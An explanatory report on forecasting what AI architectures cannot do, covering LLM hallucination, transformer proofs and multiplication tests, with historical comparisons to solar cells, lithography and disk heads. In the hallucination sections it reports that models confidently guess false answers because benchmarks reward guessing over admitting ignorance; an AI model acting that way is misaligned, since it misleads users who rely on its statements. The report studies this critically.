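# Forecasting what an AI architecture cannot do

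## What is a forecast of an architecture's limits?

A forecast of an architecture's limits is a prediction that AI systems of a certain design will keep failing at a certain task, no matter how large they are. The more familiar kind of AI forecast gives a year by which AI systems will have some ability. People often make both kinds of forecast about the same failure, then argue as if both couldn't be true.

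At a talk in New Delhi in June 2023, a computer scientist asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Altman answered that the problem would be in "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will …*, also quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who said "This isn't fixable" and called the problem "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases".

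Altman's claim gives a date, while Bender's is about a technology and gives no date, so all four combinations of true and false are possible. If language models had stopped hallucinating by mid-2025, Altman would have been right and Bender wrong. If they never stop, and nothing else takes their place, Bender will have been right and Altman wrong. Both would have been right if a company had released a reliable assistant in 2025 that worked on a different principle. Both will have been wrong if language models of the familiar type stop hallucinating in 2035.

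Neither claim has clearly been proved right or wrong yet. In September 2025, after Altman's two years had run out, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from OpenAI, wrote in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the problem persisted in the latest models. Two months later Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, found that even the best ones answered its difficult factual questions correctly only slightly more often than incorrectly. By autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) put the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the next lowest at 11%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so a model can score well by declining to answer. People still talk about hallucinations, so that part of Altman's forecast failed. Whether the problem was "much better" by 2025 depends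 on a standard he did not give, and Bender did not give one for "fixable" either.

In this report, a *limit forecast* is a claim that no system in a stated class will do a stated task to a stated standard, whatever its scale. Scale means the size of the model and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. A *dated forecast* is a claim that a capability will, or will not, exist by a stated date, whatever system provides it. A limit forecast covers every system in the class, so a single success refutes it, but no amount of waiting confirms it. A dated forecast can be settled once the date arrives, but only if its author has said what counts as success. For example, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, offered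 him a $25,000 bet. According to Marcus's posts, reproduced in Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, Suleyman's "largely eliminated" turned out to allow errors 20% of the time.

The same person can make both kinds of forecast. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus (2025) said that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year, which is a dated forecast. He also recalled predicting that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would continue to have trouble with physics. That forecast names a system and a failure but no date. Neither kind of forecast implies the other on its own. Traders on a play-money prediction market bet on the question *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, which appeared with a quotation from Bender. At one point the price was 8%. A trader could accept that price and still expect a fix in 2030, so the price is little evidence that the fault is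 permanent. Similarly, "this architecture will never do it" implies "nobody will do it by 2030" only if no other architecture will do it by then either.

### How a language model works

An architecture is the fixed plan by which a system computes. The systems in this dispute are mostly neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes training as a process that adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The architecture specifies the layers and how information passes between them, and training sets the weights. Two networks can therefore share an architecture but differ a thousandfold in size, or have learned from entirely different data.

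A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that assigns probabilities to the words that might come next in a text (*Mathematics of LLMs 2026*, 2026). Most LLMs are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; DEEPSEEK, for example, may become D, EEP, SEE and K. The network turns each token into a list of numbers. It then applies attention, the operation that distinguishes transformers from other networks. At each position, the network computes how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from the relevant ones, so that the word "it" can take in information about the noun it stands for. A transformer repeats this process in many layers, each of which takes the output of the one below. According to *LLMs*, a page of Google's machine-learning course, early layers might deal with basic syntax and deeper ones with sentiment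 or theme. Finally, the network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token.

All this is a single pass, and it yields a single token. To write a sentence, the software adds the new token to the text and runs the network again. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, compare the procedure to completing a film script whose last part someone has torn off, one predicted word after another. In symbols, the probability of a text of n tokens is a product in which each factor depends only on what came before:

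p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A standard transformer uses the same number of layers to predict each token, whether that token is a comma or the answer to a long multiplication. Much of the search for limits starts from this fact.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For each token, the network receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the weights to lower the penalty. The result is a base model, which imitates text. Post-training then refines this model, and an important part of it is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs they want and penalise others. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Both stages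 change what the network computes without changing its architecture, so two transformers of identical design can behave very differently.

Reinforcement learning has also taught models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a chain of thought, which they read back as they continue. The effect can be large. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out, checked each letter and reached the correct answer, 1.

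An LLM on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tools, such as web search, a calculator or a program that runs code. It also needs a harness, the software around the model that manages its memory, tools, retries and permissions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". *SkVM* (2026) describes a loop in which the model reasons, issues a tool call, receives the result and reasons again until the task is done. The harness passes the calls to the tools and controls how much of the history goes into the model's input.

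The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects several comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another, although the comparison did not control for computing effort. An older model, GPT-4, went from 2.7% to 28.3% on a different set of programming problems. Gertler and colleagues count the model's weights and training data as outside the harness, but they acknowledge that the border is not always sharp, since developers now post-train models together with particular harnesses. Marcus said at the World Science Festival that most recent progress had come from the harness, and that the harness "is really symbolic AI", the older tradition of explicit rules and programs. On that view, a model's success in a harness does not refute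 a forecast about the limits of the network alone. A forecaster has to say in advance whether the forecast covers the network alone or the network with its harness.

### Three grounds for predicting a limit

Forecasters derive an architecture's limits from proofs about its computation, from how developers train a model and how it generates text, and from failures already observed. In many published claims, they combine these three kinds of evidence without saying so, although the three differ considerably in strength.

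A proof shows that no setting of the weights could do the task. The simplest example concerns the trigram model, a dominant design in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues take two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of …" and "He lost it and was completely out of …". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her" the same probability, p, in both. It then errs at a rate of at least 1 − p on the first sentence and at least p on the second, which averages to at least one half. More text and better training do not help, because the design has to use more than two words to tell the sentences apart.

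The mathematics is harder for transformers, and the results are less tidy. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* describes work by Binghui Peng and colleagues on questions that combine facts, such as the birth date of Frédéric Chopin's father. They proved that a transformer with one layer cannot answer such questions once the set of possible questions is too large for its number of parameters. In December 2024 Peng and others published a proof that transformers with many layers also cannot solve certain tasks of this type. Peng points out that a larger model can solve much harder problems, but that the difficulty returns when the problems grow as well. A limit forecast must claim that there is a task no model can do, which is stronger than claiming that for every model there is a task it cannot do.

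A proof is certain if its assumptions hold, so the only uncertainty is whether they describe the system in use. For example, a bound on a single pass may not hold once the model writes a chain of thought. Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that intermediate steps let a transformer solve a wider class of problems. Ye cautions that this result concerns what a model could compute (its expressivity), and that training may never find the weights that do it (its learnability). Some proofs are too general to be useful. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) lists the halting problem among the constraints on LLMs. This is the theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. The limit applies to all computers, so it gives no reason to prefer one architecture to another.

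Arguments from training and text generation concern what a system will tend to do, given what its developers reward. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told O'Brien that models are "just sort of designed to predict the next word" and so will do it wrongly at "some rate". This is plausible, but the rate could be one in ten or one in ten million. To generate true statements, a model must in effect tell them from false ones, and Kalai and colleagues show that its error rate in generating statements will be at least about twice its error rate in telling true from false. For example, a model can't work out birthdays from a pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

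This limit comes from how the model is trained, not from the transformer architecture. The analysis does not rely on next-word prediction either, and would apply to any base model that matches the statistics of its training text. Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know". They say hallucinations persist largely because of the tests developers use to judge models. Most of these tests give zero for both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, so guessing raises a model's expected score. Researchers can use arguments of this type to predict a failure and even its size, but the predictions hold only as long as the training method stays the same.

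A forecast can also overreach when it reasons from how the model produces text. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* states that an LLM has no mechanism for planning or backtracking within a single pass, and concludes that any appearance of such reasoning is a repetition of patterns from the training data. But a model with a chain of thought makes thousands of passes, and can write down a guess, reject it and try another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of a reasoning model that considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as answers to a riddle before it settles on the coffee bean. The premise about single passes does not rule out this behavior, whether or not one calls it planning.

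Extrapolation from observed failures is the most common ground for forecasting an architecture's limits, and in principle the weakest. In Hoffmann's interview *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus recalls a 1998 experiment in which he trained small neural networks to reproduce binary numbers, using only even numbers. The networks could handle new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the training data never included a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that neural networks handle cases between their training examples well and cases beyond them badly, and he has applied this conclusion to every generation since. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) similarly infers limits that are "architectural rather than scale-dependent" from the failures of modern LLMs.

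Observing a failure does not reveal its cause, which makes an architecture's limits hard to forecast. *The definition of insanity is doing the same thing over and over*, by Marcus, lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral, Llama and Grok, all of which hallucinate, and infers that hallucination is "absolutely core to how LLMs work". But these models share more than an architecture. Their makers pre-trained them towards much the same objective and compete on many of the same tests, and Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to that training and testing. Good experiments can narrow down the possible causes. To test whether GPT-3 multiplied badly because it lacked practice, Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues trained it on 1.8 million worked examples. It then did well on problems like those it had seen, but was right only 2% of the time when multiplying a four-digit by a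 three-digit number, a combination missing from the examples. The result rules out a shortage of examples as the only cause, but a simple fix may still exist. Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland trained a transformer to add numbers of up to 20 digits and marked the position of each digit in the input. The model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with 3% without the marks.

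### Who uses such forecasts

Researchers use forecasts of an architecture's limits to decide what to work on. Andrew Wilson of New York University told Quanta Magazine that work on the limits of transformers should help the field decide whether "transformers are really the architecture we want to embrace for universal learning". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists five faults, including hallucination, that it says will persist under scaling, and calls for research into new designs instead of ever larger models. Gary Marcus wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules or search. The reason behind a forecast matters for this choice, because a fault that comes from the training objective will recur if a laboratory replaces the transformer but keeps the objective.

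People who deploy AI systems need to know whether a weakness is temporary. A hospital may wait if it expects hallucinations to vanish next year, but if it believes they are permanent, it has to pay for checking for as long as it uses the technology. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* considers them permanent and recommends using LLMs to generate ideas that people or other programs then verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious about the future, stating only that current techniques can lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

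Third, investors and policymakers can use limit forecasts to test the claim that scaling will be enough. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that about half a trillion dollars had gone into a premise he had long thought unlikely to succeed. A sound limit forecast would show that further scaling cannot produce the missing ability, but not when investors will put their money elsewhere. When Hoffmann asked whether the industry would change course, Marcus said he knew it would but didn't know when.

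Defenders of current systems reply that critics name a limit and the next model removes it. This is partly true. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the leading systems could not reliably pass professional exams in law and medicine, write working software from a simple prompt, or match experts on PhD-level science questions. Three years later, leading systems did all of these. The same report lists what most experts agreed AI could not do as of December 2025, including projects of several days without help, useful housework by robots, and mathematics that requires novel insight. The list records the state of that year's systems, without specifying which architecture it covers or whether a larger model would do better, so entries may well drop off it.

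But the defenders' answer is itself a forecast that extrapolates from past successes. It holds only if the limits that models have overcome are typical of those critics named, and if those models still belonged to the class the critics meant. The following sections examine the record on both conditions, beginning with technologies other than AI.

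## How have forecasts of limits fared in other technologies?

Some of engineers' forecasts about the limits of particular designs are old enough to check. A limit published in 1961 for the simplest type of solar cell still holds. Chip engineers' forecasts of the limits of optical lithography, which prints circuits with light, repeatedly proved wrong from the late 1970s onwards. In disk drives, different firms reached the supposed limit of the same part at very different levels of performance, so it is doubtful that the part was limiting them.

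### Solar cells with one junction

A solar cell is a piece of semiconductor in which light frees electrons to flow as a current. Light comes in packets called photons, and a photon can free an electron only if its energy exceeds the material's band gap, which is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV) for silicon. A photon with more energy than this still frees only one electron, and the surplus turns into heat, so a 3 eV photon yields no more electricity than one just above the band gap.

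Sunlight contains photons of many energies, so a cell with a single band gap always wastes some of it. A small gap catches most of the photons but gets little from each, while a large gap gets more from each photon but misses most of them. Shockley and Queisser (1961), in *Detailed Balance Limit of Efficiency of p-n Junction Solar Cells*, calculated the best compromise. They treated the sun as an ideal radiator at 6000 K and wrote the band gap as a multiple of the sun's thermal energy, x_g = E_g/kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the sun's temperature. The share of the incoming energy that survives both losses is

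u(x_g) = x_g · ∫ x²/(eˣ − 1) dx ÷ ∫ x³/(eˣ − 1) dx

where the first integral runs from x_g to infinity and the second from zero to infinity. The first integral counts the photons above the gap, and the factor x_g credits each of them with the gap energy only. The second gives the total energy of the sunlight. The share peaks at about 44%, for a gap of 1.1 eV.

The 44% figure applies to a cell at absolute zero. At ordinary temperatures the cell loses more energy, because anything that absorbs light must also emit it. Some of the freed electrons fall back into the gaps they left, called holes, and give off photons. The cell radiates in all directions but receives direct sunlight from only a tiny patch of the sky. This loss lowers the cell's voltage, and drawing useful power lowers it further. For a cell at 300 K, Shockley and Queisser calculated a maximum efficiency of 30%.

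Other researchers had already published limits for solar cells, calculated from measured properties of real materials, such as how long freed electrons last before they fall back. The field generally accepted these limits as theoretical, but Shockley and Queisser objected that such measurements describe the materials of the day. They drew an analogy with an engineer who doesn't know the second law of thermodynamics. The engineer could calculate the efficiency of a given steam plant quite well, but not how much it might improve with less friction or better heat exchangers.

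They therefore assumed a perfect material, in which electrons fall back only by emitting light. The current from electrons falling back was about ten orders of magnitude larger in actual cells than in this ideal, and they said they didn't know how close any real material could come. Their limit was at most about 50% higher than the older one for the band gaps that mattered, but the room for improvement over existing cells could be more than twice what the older limit implied.

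Sixty-five years later, no cell of the kind they described has passed 30%. NLR's *Best Research-Cell Efficiencies* (2026), a chart of records from a US government laboratory, lists a gallium arsenide cell as the best single-junction cell in ordinary sunlight, with an efficiency of 29.1%. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) gives 28.1% for a large silicon cell and 28.0% for a tiny cell made of perovskite, a newer material. In September 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Longi raised the silicon record to 28.29% (Bellini, 2026, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*).

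Other cells exceed 30% because they have more than one junction. A tandem cell has a material with a large band gap on top of one with a smaller gap. The top layer absorbs the energetic photons, wasting less of their energy, and the rest pass through to the layer below. *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (Ojha, 2026) describes the latest example. NLR lists a three-junction cell at 39.5% and a four-junction cell, under light concentrated 665 times, at 47.6%. These results don't refute the 1961 limit, since its derivation assumes a single band gap, but they show that a good forecast for single-junction cells was a poor guide to what solar power in general could achieve.

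### Optical lithography

To make a chip, manufacturers coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A machine called an aligner then positions a template, the mask, and projects its pattern onto the resist. Smaller features make faster chips, so the industry has always cared about the smallest feature an aligner can print. In the late 1960s this was 10 to 15 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre).

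From 1977, experts confidently predicted that light would soon reach its limit and that X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, would replace it. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, studied why they were wrong. She collected data on every commercial product development project in the aligner industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. Her paper, which appeared as a journal article in 1995, traces the predictions to a formula from optics:

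resolution = k₁ · wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Resolution here is the size of the smallest image the aligner can focus, so smaller is better. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and Henderson treats it as the size of the lens. The factor k₁ accounts for much of the rest of the process, including the resist's chemistry.

In 1977 experts took k₁ to be about 1 and believed that the numerical aperture could not go much beyond 0.167. The aligners of the time used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres (nm), which gives 0.436 ÷ 0.167, or about 2.6 µm. Experts thought that wavelengths below about 240 nm would be hard to use, which put the final limit at 1.44 µm. (Henderson calls the 240 nm light the "i-line", a name that belongs to light of 365 nm.)

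The figure of 0.167 also seemed to have physics behind it. A wafer is never perfectly flat or perfectly placed, so the image has to stay sharp over some distance above and below it. This distance, the depth of focus, is

depth of focus = k₂ · wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²

with k₂ equal to 0.5. A larger lens therefore improves resolution but reduces the depth of focus faster. Chipmakers in the early 1980s wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. If one sets the second expression equal to three times the first, the wavelength cancels out and the numerical aperture comes to 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.167. On these assumptions larger lenses were useless, and a shorter wavelength was the only way forward.

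Each assumption stopped being true over the following years. The table shows the values in Henderson's account and the limit the same formula gave after each change.

| Assumption | Around 1980 | Later | Limit after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest usable numerical aperture | 0.167 | above 0.4 | 0.9 µm with 436 nm light, about 0.5 µm with shorter wavelengths |
| Depth of focus needed, relative to resolution | 3 to 1 | about 1 to 1 | 0.48 µm, with a numerical aperture of 0.5 |
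| k₁ | 1.0 | 0.8 in factories, 0.5 or less in laboratories | about 0.2 µm |

The lens assumption failed partly because the design of the machine changed. The leading aligners of the 1970s scanned the image across the wafer with mirrors, and raising the numerical aperture of such mirrors beyond 0.167 is very difficult. Aligners with refractive lenses, which bend light through glass, appeared in 1978, and by 1980 it was clear that customers would adopt them widely. Lenses also improved more than experts expected, since they believed lens-making was a mature science with little left to gain. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, then entered the industry and made a series of advances that their Western rivals took years to match.

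The other two assumptions failed because of work outside the aligner companies. Chipmakers learned to control their processes closely enough to work with a third of the depth of focus they had once needed. Better resists, tighter production control and finer alignment brought down k₁. Experts had treated k₁ as a constant of nature, although, as Henderson observes, it summarised an enormous amount of poorly understood knowledge about how a factory worked.

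Meanwhile, the alternatives to optical lithography had to meet a rising standard. The first X-ray aligners aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 µm, but by the early 1990s X-ray aligners had to come close to 0.1 µm to compete. X-ray masks were fragile and had to be the same size as the finished pattern, whereas optical masks could be five times larger. IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography* describes how mask makers adopted electron beams, another alternative, to produce the accurate masks that optical aligners needed.

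In the next forecast that Henderson's paper records, experts in 1994 put the limit at about 0.20 µm. At the rate of progress at the time, this meant that another technology would replace optical lithography in leading applications within three to four years. That forecast also failed. Griff Resor recalls a later industry plan in which optical lithography would end after the 0.13 µm generation, and one of four alternatives would have to print features of 0.10 µm. The industry's 1999 roadmap proposed up to five technologies for 0.10 µm and seven for 0.07 µm. Semiconductor Digest's *So many options, so little time* objected that no equipment maker could afford to develop them all, and that the roadmap did not account for how far engineers could still extend optical methods.

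Chipmakers extended optical lithography far beyond its predicted limits. According to the industry website SemiWiki, X-ray lithography rested largely on the false assumption that optics would stop at 0.25 µm, and optical machines went on to make chips of the 14 nm generation. By then the name of a generation no longer matched the size of any particular feature, so the comparison somewhat overstates the progress. Chipmakers turned to extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, for their finest layers at the end of the 2010s, about four decades after the first predictions that conventional light had reached its limit.

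### Disk-drive heads

Technology forecasters often use the S-curve, a plot of a technology's performance against the effort put into it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology approaches its limit. A manager who sees the curve flatten is supposed to conclude that the limit is near and prepare to switch to another technology.

Clayton Christensen tested this advice on disk drives in a 1992 study, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*. One of his cases was the head, the part that reads and writes magnetic marks on a spinning disk. A better head can handle smaller marks, so the disk stores more in the same area. Early heads had cores of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, which manufacturers ground to ever finer dimensions. When some manufacturers judged that this approach was nearing its limit, they switched to thin-film heads, made by depositing and etching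 thin layers of metal.

Christensen found that firms using ferrite heads slowed down at different storage densities. If ferrite had a fixed limit, they should all have slowed down at about the same one. Some firms got far more out of the same type of head than others, and kept improving it past the point where competitors had given up. Where the curve flattened therefore depended on what a company's engineers could do and what its managers were willing to pay for, as well as on the properties of ferrite.

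Christensen also suggested that the forecast could cause the slowdown. A firm that expects its current heads to stop improving moves its engineers to the replacement, so the current heads stop improving. Henderson, drawing on this finding, makes a similar point about lithography. If X-ray machines had taken over on schedule in the 1980s, historians could have attributed the change to the wavelength of light, and the formula would have seemed to prove them right. When an industry abandons a technology at its predicted limit, it doesn't find out whether the limit was real.

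Comparing firms can rule out a physical limit but cannot confirm one. If two firms stall at different points with the same component, the lower point was not a physical limit of the component. If all the firms stall at the same point, they may have reached a real limit, or they may share a mistaken assumption, as the aligner industry did about its lenses. The comparison is also imperfect for disk heads, because storage density depends on the disk and the electronics too, so a firm with better disks could get more from the same head.

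### Physics alone was not enough

Deriving a limit from physics rather than experience does not guarantee that it will hold. Such limits seem to have held in aviation, where engineers used fundamental physics to predict the limits of piston engines before the turbojet replaced them. Lithography forecasters also started from a correct law of physics, the resolution formula, but their forecasts were wrong because they put the wrong numbers into it.

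The 1977 forecast was well above the limit set by physics. In air, the numerical aperture of a lens cannot exceed 1. For a pattern of evenly spaced lines printed in a single exposure, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25, because below that the lens captures too little of the light to form the pattern. With 436 nm light, these values give a limit of about 0.11 µm, more than twenty times finer than the 2.6 µm that experts calculated for the same light. Nearly all of the difference came from assumptions about lenses, factories and resists. Even the 0.11 µm limit applies only to 436 nm light, in air, with a single exposure. The industry later got around all three conditions by using shorter wavelengths, putting water between the lens and the wafer to raise the numerical aperture above 1, and printing a single layer in several exposures.

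Shockley and Queisser calculated the efficiency limit of a solar cell from the temperatures of the sun and the cell, the sun's size in the sky and the band gap. Wherever the quality of the material mattered, they assumed the best value that physics allows. Better manufacturing could therefore bring a cell closer to the limit but could not change the limit.

NLR lists a single-junction gallium arsenide cell at 30.8%, above the 30% limit forecast in 1961. That cell works under sunlight concentrated 232 times, whereas Shockley and Queisser had explicitly confined their limit to flat cells without concentrators. Lenses or mirrors make the sun fill more of the sky as seen from the cell, which reduces the disadvantage of radiating in all directions. Shockley and Queisser had also excluded the possibility that one very energetic photon might free two electrons, an effect that other physicists had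 already observed. The 30.8% cell falls outside their forecast, and they published the exclusions before it was built, so the exclusions don't look like excuses.

Later calculations raised the limit from 30% to about 33% by using the measured spectrum of sunlight and placing a mirror behind the cell, so that it radiates from one side only. This revision is small compared with lithography, where the supposed final limit went from 1.44 µm to 0.2 µm in under twenty years. Still, a cell at 31% in ordinary sunlight would have refuted the published figure without refuting the reasoning behind it.

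Three cases can't establish how often forecasts of limits fail, and researchers tend to write about surprising cases. Henderson cites several more old technologies that improved sharply once a rival appeared, including iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lighting. The cases do support a way to examine a forecast before its outcome is known, by listing every quantity in the argument and asking who could change it. For optical lithography, those people included lens makers, resist chemists and the chipmakers themselves, but nobody could change the quantities in the argument for a single-junction solar cell in ordinary sunlight.

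A claim that large language models can't do a task may similarly depend on the length of their chains of thought, the tools in their harness, their training data and the skill of their users. Developers can change all of these without replacing the transformer. A claim about what a transformer can compute in a single pass depends on far fewer things that people can improve, so it more closely resembles the 1961 solar limit. It also covers much less of what people do with language models, just as the solar limit didn't cover tandem cells.

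## How can such a forecast be written so that it can be proved wrong?

In October 2023 someone on X told Gary Marcus that transformers can multiply, and pointed him to a paper about MathGLM, a language model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. MathGLM got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, replied that a pocket calculator would score 100% because it runs a multiplication algorithm, and that an LLM never learns such an algorithm from data. However much data LLMs train on, he wrote, they "still don't truly understand multiplication". He thought a hybrid system might well succeed, but that "LLMs on their own remain stuck".

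The post names a class of systems, a task, a standard and a cause of failure, which is much of what a limit forecast needs. But the phrase "truly understand" makes the claim impossible to refute, because a model that got every product right might still lack true understanding. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, found a similar problem in how researchers used Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument if "meaning" refers to the relation between language and the world outside it, but on that definition it gives no basis for predicting how well a system will do at tasks that take place entirely in text, such as translation. Marcus's remark about the algorithm is easier to test, because a system that has learned the algorithm should be able to multiply longer numbers than those it practised on.

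### The parts of a testable forecast

The table below restates Marcus's claim as a forecast that no system in the class will meet the standard. The numbers are one reasonable choice, and Marcus did not propose them.

| Part | Entry for multiplication |
|---|---|
| Class and boundary | Transformer language models of any size, with any training; no other program does any of the arithmetic |
| Task | Multiply two random whole numbers of 5, 10, 20 and 40 digits |
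| Success standard | At least 99% correct on 1,000 new problems at every length, at the first attempt |
| Permitted aids | Written steps; no calculator, code or search |
| Elicitation | Fine-tuning and several prompts, chosen on separate problems; enough room to finish the working |
| Mechanism | The model matches problems to similar examples and has no algorithm, so it fails beyond the lengths in its training data |
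| Refutation | One model in the class meets the standard, and a second team reproduces the result |

The class includes small transformers trained only on arithmetic. Marcus used a specialised model, MathGLM, as evidence for his claim, so the success of another specialised model should count against it. The class excludes systems that pass the sum to a calculator, because he expected hybrid systems to work. People still disagree about borderline systems even with a written rule, and a later section covers those disputes.

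A good task lets testers raise its difficulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a program that generates new algebra and arithmetic problems, including multiplications of up to 15 digits, and produces a harder level when testers change one integer. Because the problems are new, models can't have memorised the answers, and testers can add harder levels once models have mastered the easier ones. Longer numbers also test whether a model has learned the algorithm. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng observes that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily go on to ten digits.

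The number of digits is only a rough measure of difficulty, since 4,000 × 3,000 is much easier than 4,827 × 3,956. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) define a problem's load as the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of nonzero digits, so 47 × 36 has a load of 4 × 4 = 16. They tested models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Qwen family. Accuracy often fell to nearly zero above a load of 100, the load of two five-digit numbers without zeros.

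The standard for success can be that a system succeeds at least once, usually or reliably. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models arithmetic problems with up to ten digits and let them try each problem 32 times. Some problems were in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6 and is presumably rarer in training data than decimal. On six-digit multiplication in base 7, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters solved 14% of the problems at its first attempt and 84% at least once in 32 attempts. A forecast that the model would usually fail at its first attempt would have been right, but a forecast that it would never solve such problems would have been wrong about most of them.

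For most uses, reliability matters more than occasional success, because extra attempts help only someone who can tell which answer is correct. Marcus's comparison with a calculator suggests a standard of 100%, but no finite test can show that a system meets it. A system with an error rate of about 0.3% could still give 1,000 correct answers in a row.

A test's result can depend on whether the model may use tools and how much working it may write out. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations, so a chatbot's correct answer reveals little about the network unless the tester has switched the tools off. According to *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a five-digit multiplication takes about seventy tokens of working. A 40-digit multiplication involves 64 times as many products of single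 digits, so it would take thousands of tokens, and a model writing out these steps would fail a test with a short output limit even if it could do the arithmetic.

### Why failures don't prove a limit

One model that reliably multiplies 40-digit numbers would refute the forecast in the table, but even a hundred models that fail wouldn't prove it, because the next one might succeed. The philosopher Karl Popper made this asymmetry central to his account of science in the 1930s. He also held that scientists should reject a theory only when they find an effect that others can reproduce, not because of a stray report. A model that appears to succeed might have used a hidden calculator or seen the test problems in training, so the table requires new problems and a second team to reproduce the result.

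The asymmetry is weaker when the standard is a rate, because no finite set of results strictly contradicts a statement about probabilities. A model with a true accuracy of 98% would still get at least 990 of 1,000 problems right in about one of every hundred tests. Popper recognised this difficulty and answered that scientists must agree in advance on what they will treat as a refutation. For a forecaster, that means setting the number of problems and the pass mark before the test.

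Repeated failures are also weak evidence against a very low success rate. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt will fail 32 attempts in a row about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). Liu and colleagues caution that a finite number of retries cannot identify a permanent limit on what a model can do.

Even a model that fails a test every time may have the ability being tested. Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer who had experimented extensively with OpenAI's GPT-3, wrote that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In most cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, he had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. One such setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token. A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating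 the replication crisis with GPT-3?* explained that a model may then give the same wrong answer every time, even though it would almost always be right with some randomness and a way to rank its answers.

Researchers who overlook this may conclude that systems are less capable than they are, which Bowman calls underclaiming. Old evidence is a common cause. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to a reading-comprehension test, and the best model they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one version. A model from 2019 scored 69, yet later papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference and found a median gap of nearly three years between a model's release and the paper about it. Some test sets also cause underclaiming because they contain only questions that a particular model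 got wrong, so that model will score zero however capable it is.

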